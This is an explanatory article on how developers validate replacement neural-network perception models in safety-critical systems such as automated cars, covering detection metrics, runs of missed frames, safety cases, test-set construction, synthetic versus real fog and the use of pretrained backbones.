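# Validating replacement machine learning models in safety-critical perception systems

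## What a perception model does and what changes when it is replaced

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns raw sensor signals into a description of what is present and where. In a car it detects vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists; in a train, signals and people on the track; in a medical scanner, lesions. Most such systems now rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on labelled examples instead of writing rules, because nobody can specify every form a pedestrian may take in an image (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*).

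Developers often replace these networks. The network in service is the old model, and the candidate to replace it is the new model. A new model can be better on average and still miss objects that the old one found, so each replacement needs its own validation.

### From a camera frame to a braking command

A camera in a car typically delivers ten to thirty images, or frames, a second. Each frame goes into a detector, a network that outputs a list of objects. Each entry has a box around the object, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards entries below a fixed score threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame to give each object a path and a speed. It also keeps an object on the list for a while if the detector loses it. Finally, fusion combines the tracker's output with data from other sensors, such as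 radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and the system uses the result to make a decision.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) describes a simple controller that turns detections into braking commands without a tracker or a second sensor. The controller keeps detections with a score of at least 0.25, places each object on the road, and selects those that overlap a corridor 2.4 m wide. It then computes the deceleration needed to stop 2 m behind the most constraining object and chooses one of three commands: keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. Two different lists of detections therefore produce the same driving if they lead to the same command. When Pham Cong and Luong ran one detector on street images at 320 and 640 pixels, the resolution affected the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames.

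### How developers score a detector

A detector can miss a real object (a missed detection, or false negative) or report one that is not there (a false detection, or false positive). To count these errors, testers need a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the real object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) follows a common driving benchmark in requiring an IoU of 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.7 for cars. The pedestrian box would therefore count as correct, but a car box with the same IoU would count as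 two errors, a missed detection and a false one.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. For example, suppose a detector reports five boxes for a few images that contain four pedestrians in total. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score, with the precision and recall if developers set the threshold just below each box's score.

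| Score | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.80 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | no (a poster) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.40 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no (a post) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.50. Lowering it to 0.25 adds a correct detection of a third pedestrian and a second false detection. The model outputs no box for the fourth pedestrian at any score, so it misses her at every threshold.

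Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the average, over all recall levels, of the best precision the detector achieves at that recall or higher, with zero for levels it never reaches. In this example, AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over all classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.81 for cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.75.

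Mean average precision (mAP) is convenient for ranking models but is a poor guide to safety. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that misses a pedestrian 500 m away. The miss almost certainly has no effect on safety, yet the usual metrics count it the same as missing a person directly in front of the car. They conclude that such metrics make a detector look less safe than it is. The metrics can also make a detector look safer than it is. For example, a new model that detects ten more distant pedestrians than the old one but five fewer nearby ones has higher recall.

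### Single missed frames and runs of missed frames

Detectors sometimes lose an object for one frame and find it again in the next. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) treats this as a distinct type of failure. A one-frame miss is often harmless because the tracker fills the gap; as Willers and colleagues note, a pedestrian is unlikely to disappear within a few milliseconds. They rate missing an object for several consecutive frames as much more severe.

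*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many times in a row a lidar detector must miss a stopped vehicle before an approaching car could hit it. The car is travelling at 40 km/h and the detector runs at ten frames a second. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker drops the stopped vehicle and nothing triggers braking. Physics and simulation showed that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking is 0.48 s, in the worst case where it begins 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle and the car accelerates as hard as it can during the interruption. That is five more frames, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times in a row before this crash becomes possible.

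The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each frame has the same probability p of a miss, and misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses is the sum of C(55, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ for k from 14 to 55, where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues put p at no more than 6.7% for ordinary scenes, which gives a probability of about 1 in 87,000. They used 11% for crowded scenes, which gives about 1 in 490. A miss rate 1.6 times as high makes the dangerous case roughly 180 times as likely, so a new model that is slightly worse per frame could be much worse per approach. The crowded figure is higher mainly because the team had only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones, and had to allow a wide margin for sampling error. The measured miss rate was actually lower in crowded scenes (4.5% against 5.2%).

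The weak step in this calculation is the assumption that misses are independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows a distant car that a lidar detector misses three times in a row, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light. Both causes persist from one frame to the next. Salay and colleagues concede that one miss makes further misses likely for cars of unusual appearance.

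The tolerable gap also depends on the rest of the system. In the highway-following tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 s delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and on average started braking 0.6 s late. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses the rule of thumb that an error is persistent if it is present in 10 of 15 frames at 30 frames a second, since 15 frames correspond to a reaction time of about half a second. Salay's 14 frames last 1.4 s. Applying any of these limits to another vehicle requires a new analysis of its speed, frame rate and tracker.

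### Why developers replace models, and how much they change

After a network goes into service, new vehicles that look different come onto the road, and cars in the field meet rare situations that the training data lacked. Willers and colleagues describe a cycle in which vehicles send data on such cases to a data centre, developers train and validate a new version there, and the new network replaces the old one over the air or in a workshop. Developers also replace networks when testers or users find a fault, when a new sensor is introduced, or when a better network design becomes available.

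A developer may also want to widen the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, light and traffic that the system is designed for. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) defines an ODD for a public camera detector in the ISO 34503 format. This ODD includes city streets and highways, day and night, in clear, overcast, partly cloudy or snowy weather. It excludes clear nights on city streets when brightness and contrast match a pattern in which the detector had proved unreliable. Such exclusions reflect the weaknesses of one network, and a new model will have different weaknesses.

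Replacements vary in how much they change. The smallest change is retraining the same network on more or different data. A larger one is switching to a network of a different design that takes the same images and produces the same kind of output. The largest is replacing both the sensor and the network, because recordings from the old sensor no longer match what the new model will receive.

The size of a change to a perception model does not reliably predict its effect on the rest of the system. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a perception model twice with the same design and data, changing only the random starting weights, and connected the second version to a driving policy trained on the first. In a simulator, the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, fell from 98.6 to 34.9. With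 a different arrangement of sensors, it fell to 15.3. Adding a small conversion layer between the new model and the unchanged policy restored the scores to 98.5 and 91.2, so most of the loss came from a mismatch between the new model's output and the input the policy was trained on, rather than from poorer perception. Retraining the policy also worked, but in the sensor case it took 22 hours of computing, compared with less than one for the conversion layer, and it leaves the developer with a second changed model to validate.

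These falls are probably larger than most vehicles would show. The policy in that experiment worked directly on the network's internal values, which makes it very sensitive, and the driving test covered only one scenario, a right turn into dense traffic. A list of boxes with agreed meanings guards against this particular failure.

### Why retraining differs from a software fix

A programmer who repairs ordinary software can identify the lines that caused the fault and work out from the program's structure which other functions the change can affect. Retraining a model adjusts weights throughout the network, so no line of code corresponds to the repaired behaviour and the output for any case may change. These changes can include negative flips, which are individual cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between repair and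 retraining to the lack of an explicit specification of what a learned model does. A well-designed software module has such a specification, so engineers can improve it without disturbing other modules.

Researchers tested a system that estimates distance from a pair of cameras and passes the result to detectors for cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors to suit it. For one type of detector, average precision (AP) for cars still fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new distance model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were.

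For pedestrians, the same type of detector dropped from 34.4 to 27.6, although the test counted only people within 20 m, where the distance estimates had improved. The likely cause here was noisier training data on distant pedestrians, which made it harder for the detector to learn the shape of a person. Once Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training set, the better distance model raised the score from 30.5 to 34.2. They also note that when two models feed a third, their errors can cancel out, so perfecting one of them makes the whole system worse. This can happen in any system that fuses several sensors.

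### Downstream parts tuned to the old model

The score threshold is the simplest example of tuning. Suppose a new model reports the same five boxes as the table above, in the same order, but halves every score. Its AP is still 0.69. But if the threshold stays at 0.25, the box that scored 0.40 now scores 0.20 and is discarded, so recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Timing matters in the same way. If a network takes an extra tenth of a second, a car at 40 km/h travels another 1.1 m before the result arrives. If the frame rate drops from ten a second to five, a tracker set to wait for nine misses waits 1.8 s instead of 0.9 s.

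Trackers can depend on class labels too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication that summarised the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact but kept changing her class, and did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 s before impact. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a system safety mailing list, says the software restarted its prediction of her path each time it reclassified her, so it never had a reliable one. The NTSB named the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment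 as a contributing factor. If a new model's labels change between frames more often than the old one's, they would disrupt any tracker built this way, and mAP would not reveal the problem because it scores each frame separately.

Even a real improvement in detection can lead to a worse decision. Pham Cong and Luong found that, among the frames where higher resolution affected the outcome, it made the outcome worse in 34–62%, depending on the dataset and the controller. In one frame, the detector found a bus that it had missed at the lower resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the position estimate placed it inside, so the controller braked hard. The study compared one network at two resolutions, one decision at a time, so its figures do not predict how often a real replacement would do harm over a whole drive. They are still reason enough to test the new model together with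 the parts that use its output.

### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification checks that a model or system meets its written requirements, such as a recall of 0.95 for pedestrians within 30 m in daylight. Validation checks that the system achieves its developers' safety goals in its intended use. A new model can pass verification while the vehicle fails validation if the requirements leave out something that matters, such as runs of missed frames. According to Willers and colleagues, verification addresses problems that engineers know or can foresee, while validation looks for unknown ones and needs randomly collected field data because testers find these problems only by chance.

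A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stopped-vehicle calculation by Salay and colleagues is part of one. The top claim of their safety case is an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors. They calculate this limit by multiplying three factors: how often the car approaches a stopped vehicle, how likely 14 or more misses are during the approach, and how likely those misses are to end in a crash. They assume one approach every 500 m and, to be cautious, that every such series of misses ends in a crash. The probability of 14 or more misses, averaged over ordinary and crowded scenes, is about 1 in 10,000. The resulting limit is about one crash per 5,000 km, a rate far too high to justify releasing a car. Nearly nine tenths of that rate comes from the crowded scenes, which make up 67 frames.

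This structure is attractive for replacements because most of it can be reused. The claims follow from the task, not the network, so Salay and colleagues argue that after retraining, developers need only measure the frame-level miss rates again and recompute the rest. That is reasonable when only the network's weights change. A network with a different frame rate changes the number 14. If the new network's misses cluster more than the old one's did, the formula that turns a miss rate into the probability of a crash no longer holds, even if the miss rate has gone down.

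## Safety requirements and test data for a detector

Salay and colleagues calculated a crash rate from a detector's measured miss rate. Engineers who write requirements work in the opposite direction. They decide how many dangerous errors they can tolerate, then derive limits they can check by testing the detector on images. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) does this for a stop-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to show how to apply a recent specification for AI in road vehicles. The example covers one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times.

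### From missed signs per 1,000 miles to a mean average precision

The derivation starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which comes from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle. Dividing this limit by the number of stop signs the car passes in that distance gives the allowed probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if the limit were one miss and the car passed 200 signs, the allowed probability would be 0.5%.

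Each sign appears in many frames, so engineers next decide how many detections the decision software needs before it acts. They also work out how far away the detector must find the sign, given the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road surface. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 m.
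- Where there is no stop sign, the probability that the detector reports none is above 99% per frame. A car that stops for no reason risks a rear-end collision.
- The reported position is within 1.2 m of the true one.

Hawkins then replaces all three with the single requirement that the network reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs across the following conditions.

| Condition | Levels |
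|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

### Whether one score can stand for three requirements

Hawkins regards mAP as a weighted combination of the three safety requirements and accepts that developers must justify the threshold. This is difficult, partly because a detector can meet the threshold while missing too many signs. For a single class, mAP is the same as average precision (AP), which can equal but not exceed the detector's highest recall. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, with perfect boxes and no false detections, has an AP of 0.90. It meets the threshold, although it misses the sign in twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows.

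The limit on false signs applies to frames without a stop sign, which make up nearly all driving. A test set of traffic-sign images contains many other signs but few ordinary streets, so a detector could mistake shop fronts for stop signs with little loss of AP. The limit is also loose, because at ten frames a second an error rate of 1% produces a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, which the car's tracker has to discard.

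Position is the hardest requirement to translate, because it is in metres and the score measures how much boxes overlap in the image (IoU). Suppose a sign 0.75 m wide is 80 m away and appears 9.4 pixels wide in the image. If the detector draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too high, the IoU is still 0.82, which counts as correct under the usual limits. But a system that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign at 72 m, an error of almost 8 m. Hawkins proposes to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the distance limit. Developers need to show the converse, that every box that breaks the distance limit also has too little overlap, which is false in this example.

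A developer can avoid these problems by testing the three safety requirements separately, at the score threshold the car will use. mAP is still useful for ranking candidate models during development.

### Frames and whole encounters

Even the 95% requirement does not determine how many signs the car misses. Suppose a car approaches 1,000 stop signs at 48 km/h. It covers the last 80 m of each approach in six seconds, which gives the detector 60 frames at ten frames a second. One detector misses the sign in three scattered frames of every approach. Another detects 950 of the signs in every frame but never detects the other 50, perhaps because they are faded or half hidden. Both detectors find the sign in 95% of frames, but with the second one the car fails to stop at 50 signs.

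Misses are not independent here, just as they were not for the stopped vehicle, so the per-frame rate is not enough. The original limit, in missed signs per 1,000 miles, therefore needs a requirement on whole approaches. For example, in a stated share of approaches, the detector might have to report the sign in five of ten successive frames before the car reaches the last point where it can brake comfortably. Testing this requires recordings of complete approaches, and the sample size is the number of approaches, not the number of frames.

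### Building the test set

Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign, for a car meant for the UK. The camera used to take them was different from the car's but had comparable performance and the same resolution. Staff removed the signs that do not apply on UK roads, but this did not add what was missing, such as signs used only in Britain or streets where people drive on the left.

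Hawkins also requires an equal number of samples for each sign and samples of every viable combination of conditions. To balance the classes, developers merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus images of speed limit signs. Covering the combinations is much harder. The levels in the table give 1,728 combinations, so 52,000 images would average about 30 per combination, which is less than one per class of sign. Some combinations are not viable, but most of the rest will have few real examples or none. In the example, heavy rain is too rare, and developers fill gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

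Developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, which they use to choose among candidate models. People outside the development team build a separate verification set for the chosen model. This set contains extra images at the limits of each condition and images of combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Training and test data may not be independent even when they are stored in separate files. Willers and colleagues warn that successive frames are nearly identical and that recording vehicles often return to the same places. If developers divide such images at random, the test set will contain near copies of the training images and the test score will be too high. Developers should instead divide the data by drive and location. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and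 Huang (2026) similarly kept all frames of a scene in the same set when they divided real fog images.

Willers and colleagues point out that a test score predicts performance on the road only if the test data follow the same distribution as the data the network will receive there. Deliberately adding rare situations breaks this condition, so a verification set that mixes ordinary driving with extra difficult images yields a score that measures performance on neither. It is better to use two separate sets: a random sample of the ODD to estimate how often the detector fails, and a set of hard cases to find where it fails.

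Both sets need results for each slice, a subset of cases that share a condition. Suppose a detector finds 99% of signs in normal weather and 60% in heavy rain, and heavy rain makes up 5% of driving. Its overall recall is 97%, which conceals its poor performance in heavy rain. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as windy, rainy nights, and estimates the failure rate in each one separately. The uncertainty of each estimate is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations, so it falls from 0.2 after eight observations to 0.002 after 998. On people detection in a public driving dataset, this method revealed gaps in the data and situations with weak performance that a single failure rate had hidden. It also lists the situations in which developers need more recordings.

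### Haze, synthetic fog and real fog

Hawkins considers fog particularly difficult for this car's camera and wants the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The evidence is a test with artificial haze. Testers blend each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single flat colour. The chosen network, Model 3b, keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to ε = 0.5. Hawkins does not report how human drivers perform, so the result does not show how the network compares with them.

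The method comes from *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to classifiers, networks that name what an image shows without locating it. The test images were German speed-limit signs, 32 pixels square. For each image, a search finds the amount of haze at which the classifier first makes a mistake. Model 3A was the most accurate on clear images (98.8%, against 98.4% for 3B), but 3B was better above a haze level (ε) of about 0.7. Both networks assigned a blank image to one class of sign, which made that class seem almost unaffected by haze. *DeepCert* measured accuracy on images of single signs, and Hawkins does not explain how the test was adapted to mAP and to a detector that must also find the sign in a full frame.

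The haze formula also applies the same ε to the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard optical model of fog, ε at distance d is 1 − 0.05^(d/V), where V is the visibility, taken here as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. For a sign 80 m away, an ε of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m, or fairly light fog. At a visibility of 50 m, the same sign has an ε of 0.99, which drops to 0.5 only when the car is within 12 m. For comparison, the fog levels in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) have visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m. The haze result therefore supports the 80 m requirement only in light fog. Hawkins mentions that one way to deal with such a limit is to allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

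A more realistic simulation may still fail to predict performance in real fog. Mohamed and Huang added simulated fog that thickens with distance to driving images from the Waymo Open Dataset. They trained three versions of one detector design, one on clear images, one on images with fog at a fixed visibility of 150 m, and one on images with fog at visibilities from 50 to 300 m. They tested all three in simulated fog at 150 m and on 1,140 images of real fog.

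| Training images | mAP in simulated fog | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog, fixed visibility | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog, mixed visibility | 0.319 | 0.059 |

A developer who tested only in simulated fog would have replaced the clear-weather model with one of the others and gained nothing in real fog. The real images came from a different region, which probably explains part of the very low scores in the last column, but not why the other models' advantage disappeared. Looking more realistic also does not make simulated fog a better substitute for real fog. In 440 comparisons, people judged this simulated fog more realistic than fog from an older method 93% of the time. But when Mohamed and Huang pretrained detectors on the two kinds of simulated fog and then trained them further on real fog, they found no reliable difference in performance.

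Other evidence is more favourable to synthetic tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares results on artificially degraded images with results in real bad weather, for networks that label every pixel. It finds that the two correlate and concludes that synthetic tests are a reliable substitute. For individual conditions, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a strong correlation for snow but only a weak one for fog. A strong correlation across many networks mainly helps to rank them, and does not show that a network with an mAP of 0.9 in synthetic fog will reach 0.9 in real fog.

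Testers can set the density of synthetic fog exactly, whereas recordings of real fog usually lack visibility labels. This makes synthetic fog useful for finding the density at which a detector starts to fail. But to support a claim that the detector works in fog, testers need recordings of real fog, ideally with measured visibility.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Because mAP counts harmless and dangerous misses equally, researchers have proposed several metrics that weight errors by their consequences. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safety distance, and also accounts for how long the system needs to detect it. Other metrics use the time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. *EPSM* (2025) combines this time with the severity of the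 possible collision. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises time-based metrics because they treat only objects on a collision course as critical and need a threshold to separate critical objects from harmless ones.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

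a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the closing speed, R is the distance to the object and t is the delay before the brakes act (0.3 s in the study). If a car at 50 km/h misses a stopped vehicle 60 m ahead, a is 1.7 m/s², which is comfortable. At 20 m it is 6.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. The score for a missed object is the highest value during the miss. For a false object, it is the average deceleration multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed that the car would lose for no reason.

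Between 65% and 93% of the errors in the study were below the thresholds for critical errors. The weighting can also change which of two systems ranks better. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, the CenterPoint system reported more false cars than the AB3DMOT system (40,172 against 36,239). But AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer, and its total unnecessary loss of speed was about 50% higher.

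These scores still contain many false alarms. The calculation does not account for lane positions, and about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding cases to examine, not for certifying a system.

The formula also works for stop signs if R is the distance to the stop line. A car that detects the sign at 80 m must decelerate at 1.3 m/s² from 50 km/h, but at 5.4 m/s² from 100 km/h. The 80 m in Hawkins's requirement would therefore be enough for a car driven only in towns, but too short for one that also uses fast rural roads.

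Misplaced boxes also affect safety, because a car brakes late if an object appears farther away than it is. An object that appears too close mostly makes the ride less comfortable. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores a box by whether it covers the whole object as seen from the car and lies no farther away than the object. In simulation, a metric that combines this score with a standard one had a correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.70 for mAP.

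Two of their experiments show how such a metric can change the choice of model. Adding data from roadside lidar to a car's own lidar raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. When the score penalized boxes placed too far away more strictly, the gain was only 0.7 points (55.1 to 55.8). They also trained a combined detection and planning network to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who compared the two networks only on the standard score would have rejected the one with the lower collision rate. The collision rates come from recorded drives in which other road users could not react, so the size of the improvement on the road is uncertain.

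A third approach feeds the detections to the planner and measures how far the resulting path departs from the path the planner produces when given the true objects. This measurement is closest to the driving task, but it depends on the planner, so developers have to repeat it when the planner changes.

### Which requirements carry over to a new model

Developers can keep much of the derivation when they replace the network, as they can with the safety case of Salay and colleagues. The table gives the conditions for the stop-sign example.

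| Requirement | Carries over if |
|---|---|
| Missed signs per 1,000 miles | the car's use and the roads stay the same |
| Detection within 80 m | top speed and braking stay the same |
| 95% of frames, and the limit on false signs | frame rate and tracker stay the same, and errors are no more clustered than before |
| mAP of 0.90 | developers show again that it guarantees the other limits |
| Ranges of rain, fog, light and damage | the ODD and the camera stay the same, and the new design has no new weaknesses |

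The ranges need review even if the ODD is unchanged, because Hawkins derives them partly from the known weaknesses of the machine learning method. A new network design might work well in glare but fail on small signs, and the list does not include sign size.

Developers must extend the test set when the car gets a new camera, when they widen the ODD or when the roads change. Willers and colleagues give two further reasons, sensor ageing and differences in how sensors are mounted. Old recordings may remain useful after a change of camera, but similar specifications for the two cameras are weak evidence that they will. A better check is to mount both cameras on one vehicle, record the same drives and compare the new model's results on the two sets of images.

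Failures in service should become permanent tests. When a detector misses a faded stop sign at dusk, the developer saves the recording of the whole approach, labels it, notes the conditions and sets a pass criterion that every later model must meet. If the developer also trains on that recording, a pass shows only that the network has learned this example, so the test also needs other recordings of the same situation, such as different faded signs at dusk.

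A collection of cases that the old model failed cannot show that the new model is better overall. The old model scores close to zero on these cases, so almost any other network will do better, even one with more failures in total. The comparison also needs cases that the old model handled correctly and a random sample of ordinary driving.

### Repeated use of one test set

Willers and colleagues note that developers often continue training until the network reaches its target on the test set. Each time developers use a test result to decide what to change or which model to keep, they fit the model a little more closely to those images, even if the network never trains on them.

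Choosing the model with the best test score can produce an apparent improvement by chance. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true recall of 95%, and a developer tests each on 1,000 independent signs. Their measured recalls will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3% on average. It will appear to miss about a quarter fewer signs, although it is no better than the others. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the effect smaller, but it can accumulate over a long series of replacements.

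Hawkins's separate verification set prevents this the first time a model is verified, because developers choose the model using the internal test data. The protection weakens once the verification set has influenced the design, which happens if developers use the results of a failed verification to improve the model, or if they verify the next replacement on the same images.

The developer can reduce overfitting to the test set by reserving unseen recordings for each release, limiting who sees detailed results and logging every use of the set. The old model should also run on the new recordings, because its stored score may be too high for the same reason. A fair comparison requires testing both models on data that was not used to select either one. Recordings that are no longer independent can move to the permanent collection of known cases, where tests on them can still show whether an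 old failure has returned.

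## Building the new model from a public pretrained model

Developers usually start with a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large collection of general images, rather than with random weights. They then train it further on data for their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Anyone can download the weights of a public pretrained model, so a small team can build on training it could not afford to do itself. The starting weights affect how well the finished detector works in fog, darkness and unfamiliar streets, and the detector can also inherit faults from them.

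### From published weights to a working detector

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The developer downloads the weights and removes the layers that produced the original output, such as a list of object names. The remaining layers, the backbone, turn an image into features, which are numbers that describe what each part of the image contains. The largest backbone in *DINOv3* (2025), for example, divides an image into patches 16 pixels square and describes each patch with 4,096 numbers.
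2. The developer attaches a detection head, a smaller network that turns features into boxes, classes and scores. The head usually starts with random weights.
3. The developer trains the network on labelled images from the task. One option is to freeze the backbone, which means keeping its weights fixed and training only the head. Another is to fine-tune every layer. Many methods lie in between, such as freezing only the early layers.
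4. The developer picks one of the saved versions from the training run, sets the score threshold and tests the result.

Images have to be processed the same way in pretraining, fine-tuning and use. Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, pretrained separate weights for each training resolution because the position information stored in their network depends on image size. When they converted images to greyscale, they had to do so at all three stages.

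### Early findings on accuracy and robustness

In 2018 it was unclear whether pretraining improved detectors. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) trained the same detector on 118,000 everyday photographs from COCO, a public dataset, starting either from random weights or from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. After a typical training run, the pretrained version had an average precision (AP) of 40.3, against 36.8 for the version from random weights. After a run three times as long, the version from random weights had caught up, with 41.3 against 41.1, and was slightly better at placing boxes precisely. The researchers concluded that pretraining mainly saves time.

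Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that pretraining has benefits that accuracy on ordinary images doesn't measure. They studied adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. A classifier trained on such images was 45.8% accurate under attack, and one that was pretrained first was 57.4% accurate. Their accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same (87.3% and 87.1%). Pretraining also nearly halved the errors caused by wrong labels in the training data.

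The images in that study were only 32 pixels square, and the network classified objects without locating them. Pretraining also gave substantial protection against attacks only when it included attacks, so a developer who downloads ordinary public weights today should not expect that protection.

### Bad weather, damaged images and new cities

Common detectors lose much of their performance outside the conditions in their training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured the percentage drop in mAP from clear weather to each condition. The largest drop was 62.9%, at night. DETR had the largest average drop over the four conditions, at 31%.

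The clear images and the bad-weather images came from different datasets, so these losses include the effects of new places and cameras. Some classes also had very few examples. The losses appeared largest for buses, but the fog images contained only 23 buses and 2,134 cars. Missing one more bus in fog lowers recall for buses by more than four percentage points, and mAP gives buses and cars equal weight.

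Detectors built on large public backbones do better in similar tests. *GIFT* (2026) trained detectors on clean street images and tested them on copies with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. The table gives mAP scores for an ordinary detector (Faster R-CNN) and two detectors that use DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. One keeps the backbone frozen, and the other fine-tunes it with a method that limits how the weights can change.

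| Detector | Clean images | Average over all damage | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 42.2 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 29.8 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 44.0 | 29.3 | 25.2 | 39.5 |
| DINOv2 with limited fine-tuning | 62.7 | 43.5 | 39.8 | 58.2 |

The frozen backbone improved the score on clean images by less than two points but nearly doubled it on damaged images. This fits both early findings, since He and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because DINOv2 is also much larger than the networks in ordinary detectors. Artificial snow and fog also have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

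A large pretrained model can also be too slow for use in a car. The fine-tuned DINOv2 detector processed about five images a second on a desktop graphics card, while a car's camera delivers at least ten. A developer who switches to a smaller backbone to gain speed has to measure robustness again.

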